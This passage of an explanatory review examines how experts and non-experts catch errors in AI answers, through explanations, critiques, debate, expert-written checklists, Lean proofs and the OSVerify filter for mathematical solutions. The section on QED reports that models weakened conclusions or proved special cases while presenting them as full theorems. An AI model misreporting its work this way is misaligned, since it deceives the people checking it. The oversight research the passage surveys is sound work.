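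Legible reasoning would probably save experts and non-experts different things. An expert can redo the work, so the reasoning saves time if reading it is quicker than redoing it. Someone who can't redo the work would otherwise have to ask an expert, so reasoning that let them verify the answer would save a consultation. If it only convinced them, they would also skip the consultation, but they would miss any error in the answer.

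### Three views of who gains

One view is that reasoning narrows the gap because it gives non-experts knowledge that experts already have, so non-experts' catch rate should rise more. The invented table is consistent with this view when most errors are visible. So is an experiment with logic questions from the American law-school admission test, which contain everything needed to answer them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people recovered from 27.5% of an AI's wrong answers when they saw only the answer and from 47.5% when they also saw a language model's explanation. They also accepted more of the right answers. The experiment shows that people can gain a good deal when the question contains all the evidence, but it does not show that experts would gain less.

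Even this result is not settled. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with questions from the same test, explanations had the opposite effect on wrong answers, perhaps because the researchers' polished arguments had fewer noticeable flaws.

Explanations can sometimes help non-experts notice errors they would otherwise miss. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to judge an AI's labels for handwritten numerals in Kannada, a script used in southern India. People rated wrong labels as less correct, and decided faster, when they saw typical examples of the numeral the AI had named than when they saw the examples nearest to the image. Their ratings of right labels barely changed. The typical examples gave people the knowledge they lacked through pictures that anyone could compare, whereas a paragraph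 about an irregular mole does not give that knowledge to someone who has seen few moles.

The gap in final performance can also narrow because non-experts defer to an accurate AI. This probably explains part of the lay people's improvement in the melanoma task. It may also make the X-ray study seem to support this view more strongly than it does.

The opposite view is that reasoning widens the gap because only experts know enough to use it. On this view, experts should gain more, especially on errors that take outside knowledge to catch. Skilled outsiders did poorly on GPQA's science questions even with web access, so it is doubtful that a reader can pick up such knowledge during a review. In the skin study, lay people caught fewer errors with written explanations, while physicians caught about as many as without them. If the physicians really were resistant to the explanations, the gap did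 widen, but only because lay people did worse.

These medical experiments don't clearly show that experts catch more errors when they see the AI's reasoning. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study didn't catch more, and the lung-cancer specialists followed wrong suggestions at least as readily as the other doctors. The expert's 30-point gain on hidden errors in the invented table is therefore an assumption. The mathematicians who found missing conditions in AI proofs show how such a gain could happen, but nobody measured what they would have caught from the final claims alone.

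The last view is that people with moderate knowledge gain most, because beginners can't use the reasoning and experts hardly need it. With s at zero in the formula, a beginner with u = 5% and r = 10% gains 9.5 points, an expert with u = 80% and r = 90% gains 18, and someone in between with u = 30% and r = 60% gains 42. Zhu and colleagues' mathematically able students fit what this view predicts for experts, since they did well without justifications and no better with them.

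Doctors working outside their specialty are a natural middle group. The emergency and internal-medicine doctors benefited reliably from arrows, and the less experienced physicians benefited from help with rare blood diseases. Both results fit this view, but they concern final performance rather than errors caught. A proper test would compare people with at least three levels of knowledge on one task. Xu and colleagues tested two, students and primary care physicians, but no dermatologists or lay people.

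None of the three views fits every result, and the kind of error explains the differences better than whether the reviewer is an expert. Reviewers gained a lot on logic questions that contained all the evidence, radiologists gained almost nothing, and lay people who had to interpret a photograph did worse. These tasks differ in many other ways, so this explanation is a reasonable interpretation rather than a finding.

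The medical results may not apply to other fields. In most of these studies, much of the evidence was in an image, so the written reasoning could not contain everything the reviewer needed. By contrast, a programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can look up a cited case. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways of helping members of the public judge AI answers about science articles, and calls for further tests with specialists. It suggests that professional data curators, who know how their source texts are organised and care about getting the data right, may be less inclined to accept a language model's explanation.

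## What can help reviewers who lack the expertise

The assistant in the solicitor's office can't learn the law on time limits before each review, but other people or tools can supply the missing knowledge. A second model could point out that the client was 16 when she fell, or a lawyer could write a checklist that includes the client's date of birth. The firm could also send only some of the answers to a lawyer. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. These kinds of help differ a good deal in how much the reviewer still has to know.

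### Criticism of the answer

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques that help people checking a text notice flaws they might otherwise miss. A critique points to a specific part of the text and explains what is wrong with it, so the reviewer can judge one claim instead of searching the whole argument for flaws.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a counterexample would help almost anyone see an AI's error. The AI had solved a puzzle about a large rectangle cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. Its solution claimed that every cut must run right across the large rectangle, and specialists had marked the whole solution as correct. A square with one rectangle across its top half and two smaller squares side by side underneath shows that the claim is false. The cut between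 the small squares stops halfway up, at a point where only those two squares have a corner. This counterexample is hard to find but takes a few seconds to check, so it works as a certificate for the error. In the same test set, specialists had passed 42 solutions as fully correct, and Nie and colleagues found that five of them had a false step or lacked a necessary part.

Most criticism is less self-contained. To criticize the proof that Martin Hairer rejected, someone would have to point out that two probability distributions are not equivalent in three dimensions, and a reader who doesn't know the theory would have to take that on trust. The remark that a child's time limit starts at 18 isn't self-contained either, but the assistant can look it up. Criticism can expose any kind of error, even an omission, but reviewers have to be able to check it, or they will just have two confidently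 written texts to choose between.

Some evidence suggests that judging a proposed error is easier than judging a whole solution, but it comes from a test of a language model. Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b score solutions to First Proof problems. When it scored whole solutions, it ranked a wrong solution as more doubtful than a right one about 68% of the time. When it scored one proposed error at a time, it ranked a serious error above a trivial or imaginary one about 90% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had labeled which errors were serious, so the 90% figure partly measures agreement with a stronger model.

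### Debate before a judge who lacks the evidence

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent has a reason to attack it. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024. The debaters could read the text that the questions were about, but the judges could not, so access to the text stood in for expertise.

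Hiding a text from judges is a convenient way to make them non-experts, because the researchers still know the right answer. But it makes the judges' task easier than a real lack of expertise would. A judge who sees the relevant sentence of a story will usually understand it, but someone without legal training may read the relevant section of a statute and still not know whether it applies. Debates about a hidden text can expose errors that are clear from a quotation, and judging them requires little more than the ability to read.

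How much debate appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Khan and colleagues compared it with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and is right only half the time. Judges did better with debate, and they did worse with stronger consultants because they agreed with those consultants more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the models people consult usually choose the answer themselves and are right most of the time, so simply agreeing with them works fairly well. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method like debate had helped human judges do better than consulting a leading model in this way.

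### Reviewers who know the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments under these conditions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The model was right on 75% of them. The researchers told participants that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited on Prolific answered four questions each. For each question, they made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them could also read the model's arguments for both answers before they began. Participants were not allowed to use outside sources, including the web. The researchers did not exclude people with legal or medical training, but the first guesses were only 55% accurate, so few people can have known the answers.

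In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online, without AI tools. One group also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten people could use only the web.

| What people had | Accuracy |
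|---|---|
| First experiment: conversation with the model | 69% |
| Conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Second experiment: the model's answer and the web | 74% |
| The same, with suggested research questions | 73% |
| The web only (ten people) | 73% |

Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 75% in either experiment.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that some people in the first experiment caught the model's error by questioning it. Each of the 192 people had exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand, and 72 of them got that question right. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. Another 40 people, about one in five of all participants, caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what they learned by questioning it. Recchia and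 colleagues warn that this approach would fail with a model that consistently repeats a false claim.

The arguments for both sides seem to have made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. People who had the arguments also moved less towards the model's answer. The average shift would take someone who started at 50% confidence in that answer to about 74%, compared with 83% for those without the arguments. The overall gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy on the questions the model got right, unlike Si and colleagues, who also showed people both sides.

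The suggested research questions did not help. Among the first 67 freelancers, those who received them were slightly less accurate than the others (72% against 74%). Among the remaining 39, who earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers, there was no reliable difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A reviewer has to know which questions matter to use such a list well. For one Lojban sentence, the two possible translations differed in a single word, and the first suggestion was to look up both words, which anyone can do. A later question was whether a longer construction really meant "can only", which takes some knowledge of grammar to answer.

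The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who looks up two statements in a wrong answer and finds both true may come to trust the conclusion too.

Another possibility is that the web pointed many people to the wrong answer on these questions. The ten people who worked without the model can't settle the matter, because the researchers did not assign them at random and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Still, two of the ten scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answer.

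### How much people's own knowledge explains

An earlier experiment, reported by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. That can happen even if nobody catches an error by examining the model's reasoning. If a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right, their accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

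Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in Bowman's data. On factual questions from the MMLU test, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, the conversations that led to right answers should have been longer. The pattern fits people who either knew the answer or quickly deferred to the model.

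However, the number of messages doesn't directly measure what people knew. People also tend to ask more about the questions they find hardest, and that alone would link long conversations with wrong answers. The number of messages made no difference to accuracy on questions about long passages of text, so the reanalysis doesn't explain why people and the model did well together on those. Recchia and colleagues have shown that a good deal of the earlier success may be due to people's own knowledge, but they haven't established how much.

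### Rules written by experts

Experts can write down part of what they know for someone else to apply. *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models as reviewers. The system reads papers about perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystalline materials to absorb light. One model fills in 97 entries about the best device in each paper, such as the order of its layers. Another model, the verifier, checks whether each entry agrees with the value that experts recorded.

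This takes some chemistry, such as knowing that MAPbI₃ and CH₃NH₃PbI₃ are the same compound but that a ratio of 4:1 is not the same as 1:4. The experts' rules specify which differences in names, units and rounding the verifier should accept, and require it to reject reversed ratios, reordered layers and values that belong to another device. With these rules, three commercial models came within a few decisions per thousand of the experts, and the weakest of the three improved most.

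Yao and colleagues then gave the rules to ten open models from four families. In three of the families, the smallest model with the rules did better than the largest without them. This time the labels came from OpenAI's o3, whose decisions the researchers had audited, so some of the improvement may come from the models following o3's conventions.

The rules made the verifiers less strict. Most of the decisions the rules changed were rejections of a correct value written in an unfamiliar way, such as an abbreviated journal title. About 89% of the pairs the open models compared were equivalent, so a verifier that accepted everything would score about 89% on them. Two of the models were already too lenient, and the rules did not help them. A human reviewer whose main weakness is accepting wrong answers would need different rules, with more examples of differences that matter.

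The verifier could also see the experts' value every time, an advantage reviewers seldom have. The models that filled in the records had only the paper and separate written instructions. Those instructions improved entries that depended on a convention, but some entries got worse where the model had to match a fact to the right processing step. Yao and colleagues suggest leaving ordered layers, multi-part concentrations and stability tests to experts, but they have not yet tested this.

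The solicitor's checklist would have similar strengths and limits. With the items "ask how old the client was" and "ask whether it happened on a flight", the assistant could catch two errors that would otherwise take a lawyer to spot. But the checklist covers only the exceptions its writer thought of, and the assistant still has to recognise when an unusual case fits one of them. Conventions and known exceptions seem easier to write down than an expert's sense of which facts matter in a new case, and the solar-cell results suggest the same.

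### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Someone first has to write the theorem and its proof in the program's formal language. The reviewer then gets a result that doesn't depend on how well the proof reads. The program would reject a proof that uses the wrong theorem or replaces a step with a phrase such as "by standard arguments". If the proof uses a theorem that holds only under certain conditions, it must show that they are met.

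The program cannot check whether the formal statement means what people wanted to prove. In a formal language, Paul Nelson's question and the easier one that some models answered instead can differ only in the order of two phrases. If "there is a function" comes before "for every object", one function must work for all objects; if it comes after, each object can have its own. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement. Definitions can cause trouble too. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it would in a textbook.

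*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, reports that models also changed the question by adding assumptions, weakening conclusions, or proving a special case and presenting it as the full theorem. The system therefore compares the problem stated in each proof with the original, word by word. A non-expert can do the same if both versions are in ordinary language, but comparing an English statement with a formal one requires understanding both the mathematics and the program's definitions.

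On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician checking a result with a complete Lean proof can concentrate on the statement and the definitions behind it, but someone has to read the whole argument for a result without one.

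An outside check of OpenAI's mathematics suggests that such reading is necessary. Nie and colleagues ran their own AI system on 11 OpenAI preprints, which may or may not be among the 722. Each preprint claimed to solve a central problem in its field. The system found significant mistakes in every one, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

Formal proof helps little with most of what people ask a model. A program could confirm that a deadline of 12 May 2026 follows from the date of the accident and a three-year limit, but it would not account for the client being 16 unless someone had entered her age and the rule about children.

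### Sending fewer answers to an expert

If only an expert can judge the answers, the remaining option is to send the expert fewer of them. The mathematician Henry Cohn, whom Nie and colleagues cite, warned in September 2026 that people who publish AI-generated solutions without verifying them leave the checking to other researchers. Nie and colleagues try to reduce this checking with a filter that discards as many wrong solutions as possible while losing very few correct ones. They call this one-sided verification, because experts still read everything the filter passes, and a correct solution it discards may never be found.

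The filter, OSVerify, has two stages. The first looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in two parts of it, then in up to four smaller parts, always with the full text in view. The second takes one proposed error at a time and classifies it as serious, minor or not real, repeating the judgment 16 times. A solution's score is the highest number of "serious" votes any one of its proposed errors receives.

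Suppose the filter has three solutions to sort and discards a solution only if all 16 votes on a proposed error are "serious". In the first solution, one proposed error gets 16 "serious" votes. In the second, the most damaging proposed error gets 12. In the third, the filter finds no errors. It discards the first solution and sends the other two to the expert.

Nie and colleagues chose this cutoff of 16 votes by running the filter on 100 correct solutions and aiming to reject at most 5% of correct ones. They then tested the filter on 108 solutions, 50 of them correct, to other problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. The table compares OSVerify with a simpler filter in which the same model judged each whole solution 16 times.

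| Filter and target | Sent to the expert | Wrong solutions among them | Right solutions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions, lose at most 5% | 108 | 58 | 0 |
| Whole solutions, lose at most 10% | 90 | 41 | 1 |
| OSVerify, lose at most 5% | 61 | 13 | 2 |
| OSVerify, lose at most 10% | 58 | 11 | 3 |

At the 5% target, the simpler filter discarded nothing, while OSVerify discarded 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and two of the 50 right ones. Because the test had so few right solutions, the true share of right solutions that OSVerify discards could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

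The competition problems may also have made the task too easy. All the right solutions were official ones, and all the wrong ones came from language models, so differences in style could have helped the filter. The First Proof solutions are a better test because they include right answers from AI systems. At a 5% loss on this set, an expert would have had to read about 25 of the 59 wrong solutions with OSVerify and about 38 with the simpler filter. The researchers chose those cutoffs using the same solutions, which probably makes both filters look better than they are. They also did not measure how long experts spent on the solutions.

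The saving depends on how rare right solutions are. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, F the share of right ones that the filter loses and T the share of wrong ones that it removes. For each right solution that reaches the expert, the expert reads an average of

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

solutions. If one solution in 20 is right and the filter performs as it did on the Putnam problems (F = 0.04, T = 0.776), this comes to 5.4, compared with 20 when there is no filter.

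A reviewer who has no expert to consult should not treat a pass from this filter as approval. If 50 of 1,000 solutions were right, the filter would pass 48 of those and about 213 wrong ones, so roughly four in five of the solutions it passed would be wrong. Such a reviewer needs a filter that passes a proof only when it is very likely to be right.

The verifier in An and colleagues' system comes closer to that. It accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and specialists in each field later agreed with all 17 verdicts. With a sample this small, the verifier could still be wrong in one of every six acceptances, and the result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.
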